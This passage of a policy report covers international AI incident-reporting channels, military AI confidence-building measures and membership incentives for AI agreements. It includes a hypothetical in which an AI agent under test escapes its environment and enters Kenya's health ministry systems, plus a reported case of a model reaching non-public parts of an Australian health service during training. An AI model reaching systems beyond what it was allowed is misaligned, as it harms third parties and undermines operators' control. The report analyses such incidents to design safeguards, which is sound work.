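### Five rules to settle

Drafters should first define a reportable incident by its effects abroad. Under one workable definition, an incident must meet two conditions. First, an AI system has acted outside its operator's control or failed badly, and the effects have reached another state or may soon do so. Second, the event endangers life or an essential service, or a foreign government could reasonably mistake it for a deliberate attack. The possibility of such a mistake matters most to rivals, since a harmless intrusion into a defence ministry might cause more alarm than a costly failure in a shop.

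Yuyuan Tantian suggests that the two countries first agree on how to classify risks. Three grades would probably be enough to begin with:

| Grade | Example | Deadline for the first message |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An agent is still active in another state's systems | One hour after the government learns of it |
| Serious | The developer has stopped the agent, but it opened protected files | 24 hours |
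| For learning | A test environment failed without harming anyone abroad | Monthly summary |

Governments can meet the one-hour deadline only if companies report incidents to them promptly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours when people faced imminent danger. Even 24 hours is too long when an agent is moving through foreign networks. Members would therefore need domestic rules that require companies to call the national contact as soon as they lose control of an agent.

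Each member then names a technical contact, who can read the evidence, and a diplomatic one, who can reassure ministers. Someone must be on duty at all hours, which takes about five full-time staff to cover the 168 hours in a week and allow for holidays. That is a small expense for China but a large one for Samoa, so a regional body could run a shared desk for several small states. Members should exchange cryptographic keys in advance so that they can verify alerts, since a forged one could start the kind of crisis the channel is meant to prevent.

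The message format should be short enough to complete while the facts are still unclear. The first message needs the time, the affected system, whether the activity has stopped, what the sender doesn't yet know, and a number to call. The receiving government should acknowledge within 30 minutes that it has read the message, without committing to anything further. A fuller report can follow the next day. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, proposes starting with limited information about incidents, including cases that are already public, and negotiating detailed disclosure rules later.

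Lawyers will tell companies and ministries not to report incidents unless the agreement protects what they report. The agreement could state that a report is not an admission of fault and that nobody may use it as evidence in a legal claim. This protection need cover only the report itself, so a victim could still sue using its own computer records. Anyone who hid the incident should lose the protection.

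Finally, members have to practise using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, stress the need to talk regularly before an emergency. A short automatic test every day would show that the equipment works. Twice a year, officials could work through an invented incident in which the evidence is ambiguous and the usual contact is on leave. This exercise could reveal problems that the daily test can't detect, such as everyone answering the telephone but nobody having the authority to reply.

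### An agent under test enters a third country's system

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. A mistake in the test environment lets the agent reach the internet, and it enters one of the Kenyan health ministry's systems. Both countries belong to a channel with the rules above.

| Time | What happens | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent enters the system | None, because nobody has noticed |
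| 02:40 | Kenyan staff see strange activity coming from a data centre in Singapore | Kenya asks the other members' technical contacts whether they recognise it |
| 03:30 | The company notices, stops the agent and saves its records | The company calls the American contact |
| 04:00 | The American contact matches the company's account to Kenya's question | The United States sends Kenya an urgent alert |
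| 04:15 | Kenyan staff confirm that the activity ended at 03:30 | Kenya acknowledges and asks which files the agent opened |
| Next day | The company and the ministry compare records | The United States sends a fuller report |
| Day 30 | The ministry has repaired the system | All members receive a short summary |

For 80 minutes after noticing the activity, Kenyan officials can't tell whether they face criminals, a foreign intelligence service or an accident. The address in Singapore misleads them, because the agent was only using a rented computer there. Without the channel, they would have to ask Singapore's government, which would have to ask the owner of the data centre, and the answer might take days.

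Kenya's question carries some risk because one of the members could be the attacker. Its staff should send the time and network address of the activity but not describe the weakness in their system. The American alert should also leave out details that would help others break in. The summary to all members can wait until the ministry has repaired its system.

OpenAI disclosed a similar event from June 2026, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records.

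A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped the Australian officials responsible for that service. As Bessent described the agreement, the United States could have warned China about an incident in Australia with no duty under it to warn Australia. As a close American ally, Australia has other ways to reach Washington quickly. Kenya or Peru might have to rely on an email from the company, and their officials might reasonably suspect it was fraudulent.

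### How a channel fails

A reporting channel can fail if either side stays silent. The government that knows about an accident may hide it, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl, or the other government may refuse the call, as China's military did during the balloon dispute of 2023. In an AI crisis, a government whose urgent message is still unacknowledged after half an hour might begin to prepare for the worst. Members can agree beforehand that an unanswered message goes automatically to a second ministry and then to the embassy. They should also agree that silence alone isn't evidence of an attack, because the officer on duty may lack permission to reply.

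Too many messages can be as harmful as too few. If 100 members each sent two trivial alerts a week, the channel would carry 10,400 a year. With one urgent incident a month, only about one message in 870 would concern a real emergency. Early signs of overload would be slower acknowledgements and repeated reports of the same event. Penalties for failing to report, which Yuyuan Tantian raises as a possibility, could make this worse, since a cautious ministry would report everything. Only messages graded urgent should sound an alarm, and members should review the grades every few months.

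Mistrust of the sender is harder to see from the records. The receiver may promptly acknowledge the alert and thank the other side, then disconnect its networks because it believes the "accident" was espionage. This is a serious risk between the United States and China. Just after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne, and the American government had tightened chip restrictions that same week.

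An alert is easier to believe if the receiver can check part of it. A sender might announce that it will stop an intruding agent at 03:30, so that the receiver can watch the activity end on time. This shows that the sender controls the agent but doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a spy agency could also stop its own agent on schedule. The receiver would still need to investigate for itself, but could do so with less fear that the intrusion was about to spread.

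Even a channel that avoids all these failures helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That is sensible, but the channel needn't wait for those talks.

### Opening the line to others or building a universal one

The United States and China could open their reporting channel to other states, perhaps as a first step towards a wider agreement. New members could then contact the two governments whose companies build most frontier models. But those two governments would have written the rules, and either might refuse to let the other's allies join. Both would also be reluctant to share sensitive details as more states joined.

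A separate line between each pair of states would become unmanageable as more states joined. Ten states would need 45 lines, and the 193 members of the UN would need 18,528. With a central directory, each state needs only one entry. Kenya, for example, could look up the right American official even if it had never signed an AI agreement with the United States. The UN already keeps such a directory for cyber incidents, and adding AI contacts to it would be much quicker than creating a new organisation.

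China and the United States would probably react differently to a universal line. On 28 September China's foreign ministry stressed the UN's central role in AI governance while offering to continue its talks with Washington, Xinhua reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The United States might accept a list of telephone numbers more easily than a new body that could demand reports, because a list would not govern anyone. But without a duty to warn, each government would remain free to say nothing.

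Drafters can provide different channels for different kinds of message. The United States and China can keep a private channel for details that they would never send to 191 other governments, while the UN directory gives every state someone to call. The two countries could also each promise that if one of their companies' models enters a third state's systems, they will warn that state no later than they warn each other. Officials in Nairobi, for example, would then hear of an American accident from Washington rather than from the news, and the promise would not require adding members to the private channel or creating an international authority.

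## Building confidence about military AI among many states

Military AI is where governments have tried hardest to agree on trust-building measures in large groups. Since 2023 they have used an American declaration, a series of summits run by middle powers, and UN General Assembly resolutions. These efforts attracted quite different groups of states, so they are useful evidence of what governments will and won't join.

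Armies use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies and suggest targets to commanders. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used an AI program, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, are a narrower subject. Governments have discussed them separately since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

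### The declaration, the summits and the resolutions

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but these commitments are not legally binding. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) counts 58 endorsers and describes them as America's Western allies, although Liberia, Malawi and Morocco also joined. The endorsers first met in Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped after the American government changed in 2025.

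The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague that same week in 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a voluntary text. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea raised military AI at the UN General Assembly. Their 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and their 2025 resolution called a three-day meeting in Geneva.

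| Stage | Support | United States | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, 2023 | 57 endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | Did not endorse |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 endorsed | Led it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | 64 endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote, 2024 | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstained | For | For | Against | For |
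| General Assembly vote, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstained | Against | For | Against | For |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | 45 endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited | Did not endorse |

The A Coruña total depends on when signatures are counted. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the summit, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Three weeks later RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, counted 40, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The totals for the earlier summits probably include late signatures too, so 45 is the fairer comparison. By that count, the number of signatories fell by about 30% after Seoul. Attendance fell much less, from just over 90 governments in Seoul to 85 in A Coruña.

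### Why support rose and fell

China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul, which is the best evidence that wording matters. Just Security reports that China objected mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. But China also did not endorse the A Coruña text, which has no such passage. Two months after Seoul, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China could evidently accept the principle in narrower words and with a single partner.

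The A Coruña text went further than its predecessors by calling for practical steps such as audit trails and a named official responsible for military AI. Dawn reports that some governments were uncomfortable with the text even though it was not binding.

The change of government in Washington explains most of the American record. The Biden administration helped lead the first two summits and voted for the 2024 resolution, but the Trump administration voted against the next resolution. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. The A Coruña summit was outside the UN, and the United States did not endorse its result either, so the American objection can't be only to the venue. Just Security points to an American military strategy of January 2026 that called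 for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

Few governments followed the United States at the UN. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against in 2025, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Of these ten, only the United States, Burundi, Israel and Argentina had neither opposed nor abstained in 2024. Ethiopia and Syria abstained in 2024 but not in 2025. Losing American support for an AI governance measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean losing the support of other governments.

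Rivalry may have had more effect at the summit. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The Spanish list partly fits this account. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which rely heavily on American protection, are missing from it, but Japan, South Korea and Romania also rely on that protection and endorsed the text.

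There is less evidence that the choice of host affected how many states endorsed. Spain has close ties with Latin America, yet Chile, Ecuador and Panama were the only countries there to endorse. South Korea's summit, which followed a year of regional consultations, drew the most support. Such preparation may matter more than which country hosts. RSIS also thinks that the third summit lost some momentum when it was delayed from the second half of 2025 to February 2026.

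Some observers believe that the UN track drew states away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the same two governments sponsor both. Their sponsorship shows that they meant the tracks to complement each other, but a small foreign ministry could still decide that voting at the UN was enough and not take part in REAIM.

The gap between 45 endorsements and 167 votes probably owes most to how little the resolution asked. Other UN votes support this reading:

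- **A meeting on military AI.** In December 2025, 167 states voted for three days of talks.
- **Human control of nuclear command systems.** Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives a committee vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.
- **A UN role in civilian AI.** A November 2026 draft passed in committee by only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

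The last vote also suggests that states disagree more about who should be in charge than about the military subject itself. A large majority in favor of a meeting is therefore weak evidence that the same states would accept rules written there.

### What the UN meetings of 2026 produced

Governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole. The United States did not attend. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes Russia as open to a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. Russia's delegate opposed any binding measures and criticized REAIM as an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. China supported a new UN process. NDTV reports that India, which co-sponsored the meeting, said responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines".

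Participants discussed ideas ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Klare writes that they agreed only that more consultation would be useful. Most states wanted a lasting UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member. Several said that such a group should concentrate on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. The mandate, however, provided only for a factual summary to the General Assembly's autumn session.

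Timing was also a problem for the sponsors. The committee that could create a working group met in October, but the CCW's 128 parties would not decide the future of their talks on autonomous weapons until November. Many governments wanted to wait for that decision before committing scarce diplomats to another series of meetings.

The result was modest. The CCW parties agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia left open whether those rules would be binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so a few powerful objectors could weaken the text. A separate resolution had much broader support that October in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, according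 to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### Two proposals for adapting older measures

The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) already suggests some undemanding measures. It invites states to share their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, explore visits to military facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It sets no deadlines and names no recipient for the information. Two researchers have proposed fuller systems adapted from European ones.

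In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE, proposes extending the Vienna Document's information exchanges to military AI. Romansky, who coordinated an expert commission linked to REAIM, draws on the EU's AI Act. Because the Act excludes purely military systems, she proposes borrowing its method without its legal force.

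| Question | Miotto: Vienna Document | Romansky: EU experience |
|---|---|---|
| What would states report? | Spending, research, doctrine and training for military AI; new AI-equipped weapons; dangerous incidents | Risks of each type of use, the safeguards applied, and good practice; she leaves the exact notice open |
| Who would receive it? | The other participating states, through the OSCE's communications network and named contacts | Other states and, eventually, an oversight body; UNIDIR could convene experts first |
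| How could a state show compliance? | Answer questions and demonstrate the equipment to foreign officers | Let outside auditors examine its tests and records |
| What could stay secret? | Software, algorithms and training data | The system itself, if the auditors publish only their findings |

Suppose an army buys armoured vehicles that plan their own routes. Under Miotto's scheme, the government would list the purchase in its yearly exchange of defence plans, and any other participant could ask for clarification. The government would then invite foreign officers to watch a vehicle navigate around obstacles. The officers would learn roughly what the vehicle can do and why the army wants it, but would not see the code.

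If one of that army's drones later strayed across a border because its navigation failed, the named contact would tell the neighbour the drone's location, its type and what had gone wrong. Miotto argues that neighbours often care more about why a state has deployed a drone than about how well its software works. That is plausible in peacetime, but in a crisis they would urgently want to know whether the software had failed.

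A demonstration shows that the equipment exists and worked that day, but not how the vehicle would behave in battle, and an update could change that behaviour the following week. Miotto's measures are therefore much more useful for checking whether a state has been open about its forces than for checking a promise about how it will use them. They also leave out warships and nuclear command systems. Miotto doubts that governments will update the Vienna Document soon because of the war in Ukraine, and suggests that states inside and outside Europe copy its measures voluntarily.

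Romansky's approach starts with the risks of military AI. States would first agree which uses are unacceptable, such as a weapon that would facilitate war crimes, and which are permissible with enough testing and human oversight. She does not draft a reporting form, but a government buying the same vehicles could apply her method by reporting their risk category, who had tested them and who was responsible for their use.

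Romansky expects a body that gathers expertise to come before one that audits, and accepts that it probably couldn't punish anyone. This seriously weakens the comparison with the EU AI Act. EU members accepted the Act within a union that has shared courts, a common market and the power to fine companies, and a group containing Russia, India and the United States would have none of these. She also suggests that the EU could serve as a "moral compass" for the talks. Governments that dislike Western-led frameworks are likely to find that unattractive, even if they would accept the same risk categories from a UN working group.

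Governments could also exchange the results of red teaming, which reveal how a model acts but little about how its makers built it. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) suggest this in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, and add that other states would be more likely to believe a state that blamed an accident on a fault it had already disclosed. But an enemy could exploit a disclosed fault, and Miotto thinks states are unlikely to admit such weaknesses to rivals. A practical compromise might be to disclose that a drone can lose its way, but not how to make it do so.

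### The states most likely to face these weapons

Romansky finds that a core group of mainly European states takes part in almost every initiative on military AI, while several African and Asian states have taken part in none. The A Coruña list has the same imbalance, since 31 of the 45 endorsers belong to the Council of Europe. Ukraine is on the list, but Ethiopia, Mali, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen are not. Armies or armed groups have used drones in recent wars in all of these five countries, and people there could face AI-guided weapons long before their governments can build any.

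The proposed measures also suit producers better than buyers. A state that imports its military AI has little research to report, and may not know how the system works or whether the seller can switch it off. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that importing the technology can create dependency. She recommends careful checks before purchase, the ability to audit a system, and plans for reporting incidents and retiring equipment safely. These steps would give Ghana or the Philippines more to gain from joining than a yearly exchange of research budgets would.

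Supporters of the talks can reply that the talks gave many of these states their first formal role in discussing military AI. Every UN member could send its views to the Secretary-General, vote on the resolutions and attend the meetings in Geneva. Kenya has been one of REAIM's leading states since the Seoul summit and will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text, although India and China did not.

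The claim of a first entry is fair for military AI in general but overstated for autonomous weapons, on which developing states had already organised themselves:

| Regional meeting | States covered | Position on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Belén, Costa Rica, February 2023 | 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean | Called for binding law |
| Caribbean Community, September 2023 | 15 members | Called for binding law |
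| Freetown, Sierra Leone, April 2024 | 15 in West Africa | Called for binding law |

The Belén meeting took place a week after the first REAIM summit. The Latin American and West African meetings together covered 48 states, but only five of them (Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Panama and Senegal) endorsed the A Coruña text. The other 43 can hardly all be indifferent, since their regions had asked for something stronger. Some may share the Non-Aligned Movement's worry that voluntary measures will replace binding law, and others may have had nobody to send to Spain. Organisers would have to ask these states why they didn't endorse the text, because travel money would help only those that couldn't afford to come.

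Being at risk doesn't guarantee support either. Iran abstained in a December 2025 vote, about two months before American forces began using Maven to find targets in Iran. Its government may have doubted that a meeting in Geneva would protect it.

The Nairobi summit could offer more to states that expect to buy these systems or face them. Just Security suggests giving Global South governments better access to the companies that develop the technology. Kenya could also put purchase contracts and warnings about stray drones on the agenda, and hold regional meetings beforehand, as South Korea did.

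## Making membership worth having

A government can want an AI agreement to exist and still prefer to stay out of it. If other states stop their companies from releasing dangerous models, its people are safer even if it avoids the burden of restricting its own companies. Economists call this free riding. A designer can counter it by giving members a benefit that outsiders can't get. The benefit has to be large enough to make joining worthwhile, without spreading the danger that the agreement exists to prevent.

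### Why four states join and six stay out

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains free riding with a simple game. With ten identical states, each state that complies with the agreement lowers its own payoff by 10 and raises the payoff of all ten states, itself included, by 3. If k states comply, each of them gets 3k − 10 and each outsider gets 3k. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

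| States complying | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 60 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders | 200 |

The ten states do best as a group if they all comply. But as long as the other nine carried on, any one of them could leave and get 27 instead of 20, because it would save the 10 and lose only the 3 that its own effort gave it.

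Barrett assumes that members decide together whether complying is worthwhile for the group. Three members would each lose 1 by complying, so they would stop. Four members would each gain 2, so they would continue. None of the four would want to leave, because the other three would then stop and the leaver's gain would fall to 0. A fifth member would do better by leaving, because the other four would continue without it and it would get 12 outside instead of 5 inside.

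The stable number of members in this game is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. Here 10 ÷ 3 is about 3.3, so four states join. Barrett reaches this result even when he assumes every member keeps its promises, so better inspections alone wouldn't persuade the other six to join.

The formula also implies that an agreement can hold more members when each state's effort benefits the others less. If each state's effort gave everyone only 1.1 instead of 3, the stable number of members would rise to ten, because if any state left, the other nine would lose by continuing and the agreement would end. But each state would then gain only 1 from full membership, instead of 20. Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation among large numbers only when the total gain from it is small. This theory roughly predicts declarations with many signatories and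 few duties.

### Adding a benefit that only members get

Suppose that members also receive something worth B, such as computing time, which they lose if they leave. When all ten states are members, each gets 20 + B. A state that leaves gets 27, so all ten will stay if B is greater than 7. The 7 is what a state gives up by complying, minus the 3 it gains from its own effort.

At B = 8, a member gets 28 and a state that leaves gets 27. Suppose a rival power then offers every state training worth 2 and asks for nothing in return. If the training duplicates what members already receive, it is worth 2 to outsiders and nothing to members. A state that leaves then gets 29, which is 1 more than a member gets, so the agreement starts to lose members.

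The result changes if members can use both offers. Members then get 30 and a state that leaves gets 29, so every state stays. A club that forbids its members to accept a rival's help could therefore drive them out, because they would have to leave to get it. This is a reason for a Western-led AI framework to let its members take courses in Shanghai, and for WAICO to let its members buy American software.

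Someone also has to pay for the benefit. If every member contributed 8 and received 8, no state would have a new reason to join. The benefit has to cost its provider less than it is worth to the recipient, or the provider has to value wider membership enough to bear the cost. Even if providing the benefit to all ten states cost the full 80, together they would still be 120 better off than with only four complying.

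Real states differ far more than the ten in the game. Kenya would give up little by accepting a ban on training runs that nobody there can afford, so a modest benefit might persuade it to join. The United Arab Emirates, with its large data centres, would give up much more. The United States and China would have to provide most of the benefits, and neither is likely to accept limits on its own companies in exchange for computing time. Membership benefits can help recruit other states once those two have their own reasons to take part.

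### Nordhaus's climate club

A penalty on outsiders can work just as well as a reward for members. In the ten-state game, a penalty of 8 would leave an outsider with 19 while a member got 20. If every state joined, none would have to pay for the reward or suffer the penalty.

Nordhaus (2015) used this idea in *Climate Clubs* to design an agreement on greenhouse gases. Members would keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide emissions above an agreed level and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 countries and regions, using four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

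His figures for the United States show why a small penalty can matter. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne and the other high-income countries already members, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club with no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining, because it would avoid the tariff on its exports and collect it from the remaining non-members. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff wouldn't bring in every region, because cutting emissions would cost some of them more than the penalty.

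The poorer and more carbon-intensive economies joined least often. Canada joined in 88% of the combinations with a tariff, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Nordhaus would excuse the poorest countries until their incomes rose. An AI club would need a similar rule if, for example, it required every member to run a testing laboratory.

Nordhaus leaves out payments between members because they can unsettle a coalition. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two a better deal, and the deals can keep changing in this way. Founders of an AI agreement could reduce this risk by fixing the formula for sharing benefits before states join.

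His most doubtful assumption is that outsiders will agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that such a promise isn't credible, and they call the arrangement a "coercive trade agreement" rather than a "climate club". When outsiders can retaliate, the penalty either fails or works only if each state expects enough others to join. In their laboratory experiment, groups did better when the penalty took effect only after a majority had voted for it than when any single player could start it.

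In AI, governments have already shown they will retaliate. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its technology restrictions to more Chinese companies, China tightened its export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for many electronic products. A ban on chip sales also costs the exporter revenue and gives the buyer a reason to find another supplier, whereas a tariff brings in money for the country that imposes it.

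### What an AI agreement could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a GovAI report, examines what such an agreement could share. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Governments may want to share benefits to help poor countries grow, to let them develop their own technology, or to win diplomatic support. The table applies the report's analysis to the four benefits most likely to attract members.

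| Benefit | Cost to the provider | Value to the recipient | Risk of spreading dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Computing for each request, and lost sales if prices fall | Immediate use in clinics, schools and offices that have good internet | Moderate through the provider's servers; high if users can download a very capable model |
| Computing power | High, because advanced chips are scarce | Can train, adapt or run models, if there are skilled staff | High for chips that nobody monitors; lower for cloud services |
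| Skills | Low to moderate | Long-lasting, unless trained people emigrate | Low for testing and regulation; higher for advanced model training |
| Money | High, and unpopular with many voters | The most flexible benefit | Low directly, though a state could spend it on chips |

**Access to models** may be the cheapest benefit to provide relative to its value. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average yearly income in the poorest countries. Subscriptions for 100,000 nurses and teachers would cost $24 million a year at that price, but the company's extra cost could be well below that.

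A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter dangerous requests and close accounts, but it loses both controls once people have downloaded the model. Free downloads are also useless as a reward for joining, since outsiders get them too. Dennis and colleagues note that the best free models were already fairly close to the best closed ones in early 2025. Frontier access is therefore worth only its advantage over the free models, which may be large for a research institute and negligible for a clinic that translates leaflets.

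If AI companies charged less in some countries, customers elsewhere could pretend to be there to get the lower price. Dennis and colleagues also suspect that these companies already price their services below cost to gain users, which leaves little room for further cuts. A group of governments might have to pay the difference, as donors do for vaccines.

**Computing power** gives recipients more freedom. A university in Accra could use it to adapt a model to Twi, a Ghanaian language, rather than wait for a foreign company to do so. Providers can give away chips or grant time on cloud computers. Dennis and colleagues explain that providers can increase, reduce or withdraw cloud time as needs change. Cloud companies may also be able to check whether a customer is training a risky model. For these reasons, cloud time is the better reward for membership, although a government that wants independence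 will prefer to own the chips.

More computing power won't help much in places without engineers, electricity, local data or internet access. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues therefore favour starting with basic digital infrastructure and with narrow tools for health or farming, which pose fewer risks than general-purpose models.

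**Skills** carry the least risk and would help states implement the agreement, which needs people to test models and answer the incident channel. But Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure that only one in five AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Scholarships abroad may therefore add to the provider's workforce instead of the recipient's. Funding posts in the recipient's ministries and universities would address that more directly.

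**Money** could come from AI companies or from governments. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to poorer countries, so its income would rise with AI's economic impact. The political obstacle is that governments are reluctant to give money to other countries. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid.

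Providers may be more willing to share data and tools that also protect them. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data that helps satellites avoid collisions. Providers might share AI tools that defend hospitals or banks against cyberattacks for the same reason, since these tools stop attacks that might spread across borders. But such tools are a weak reward for membership, because a provider that gains from protecting everyone has little reason to deny the tools to outsiders.

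Sharing can also backfire between rivals. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that technology that narrows the gap between a leader and a follower may encourage the follower to race. Giving states close to the frontier money or finished services would be safer than giving them chips or training methods.

### The nuclear bargain

Supporters of an AI bargain often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promised "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Suppliers were to give special consideration to developing areas, but the treaty did not specify how much they should provide.

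Developing states received useful help, but much less than that wording might suggest. In the early 2020s the IAEA's main fund for technical cooperation had a target of roughly €90 million a year, an average of around €600,000 for each of about 150 countries and territories. The agency has used the money to train radiotherapy staff, improve crops and control insect pests. Nuclear power has spread much less than these uses. South Africa still has the only working nuclear power station in Africa, although high costs and weak electricity grids explain much of that.

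The help probably had little effect on most states' decisions to join, partly because outsiders could get it too. India and Pakistan belong to the IAEA and can take part in its technical programmes without joining the treaty. Exporters of nuclear equipment did not agree to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear activities until 1992, and by then most states had already joined. In 2008 the exporters exempted India from that requirement, so it could buy reactors and fuel without joining.

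Suppliers had more influence when they made a large, specific benefit depend on membership than when the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered only a general right to peaceful nuclear energy. South Korea had signed the treaty in 1968 but not ratified it. In 1975 it wanted a Canadian reactor, and Canada insisted on ratification before the sale. South Korea ratified that April, while the United States was also pressing it to do so.

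Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use can also spread danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised peaceful use, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. An AI provider that supplies chips on an equally vague condition could have the same argument with the recipient over what counts as peaceful use, and would find it harder to learn how the chips had been used.

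### Paying to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing states that used little of the ozone-damaging chemicals an extra ten years to comply, along with general promises of technical help. China and India, which expected to make millions of refrigerators, thought this inadequate and stayed out. Barrett explains that their absence mattered because rich countries, which had good reason to ban the chemicals even on their own, also needed to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and stop production from moving there.

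In London in 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It would pay the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needed new equipment, the fund could pay for that equipment but not for a general expansion of the factory. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

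The fund has approved over $4 billion since 1991, and members set a budget of $965 million for 2024–26. That budget averages about $2.2 million a year for each of roughly 145 eligible countries, though large producers such as China have received far more. By 2010, developing countries had almost entirely stopped producing and using the original chemicals.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Multilateral Fund |
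|---|---|---|
| Promise to developing states | Wide exchange of peaceful technology | Payment of agreed extra costs |
| Recent average per recipient | About €0.6 million a year | About $2.2 million a year |
| Available to non-members | Often | No |
| Clearest effect on joining | South Korea's ratification | China and India joining |

China and India joined soon after rich states had met their main demand, and the budget included a sum that depended on their joining. This is much better evidence than the nuclear treaty offers. But the protocol's trade penalties also played a part, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite research finding that the penalties caused some countries to join after others had. The fund might have had to offer more if there had been no trade rules, while China and India might have relied on their large home markets if there had been no fund.

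Payments would be harder to set under an AI agreement. Engineers could calculate the one-time cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but there is no accepted way to calculate what a country loses by not training a powerful model, and that loss could grow every year. The fund's method would work better for specific duties, such as hiring model testers or staffing an incident channel. A small state could bill the other members for five duty officers.

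### What is on offer in 2026

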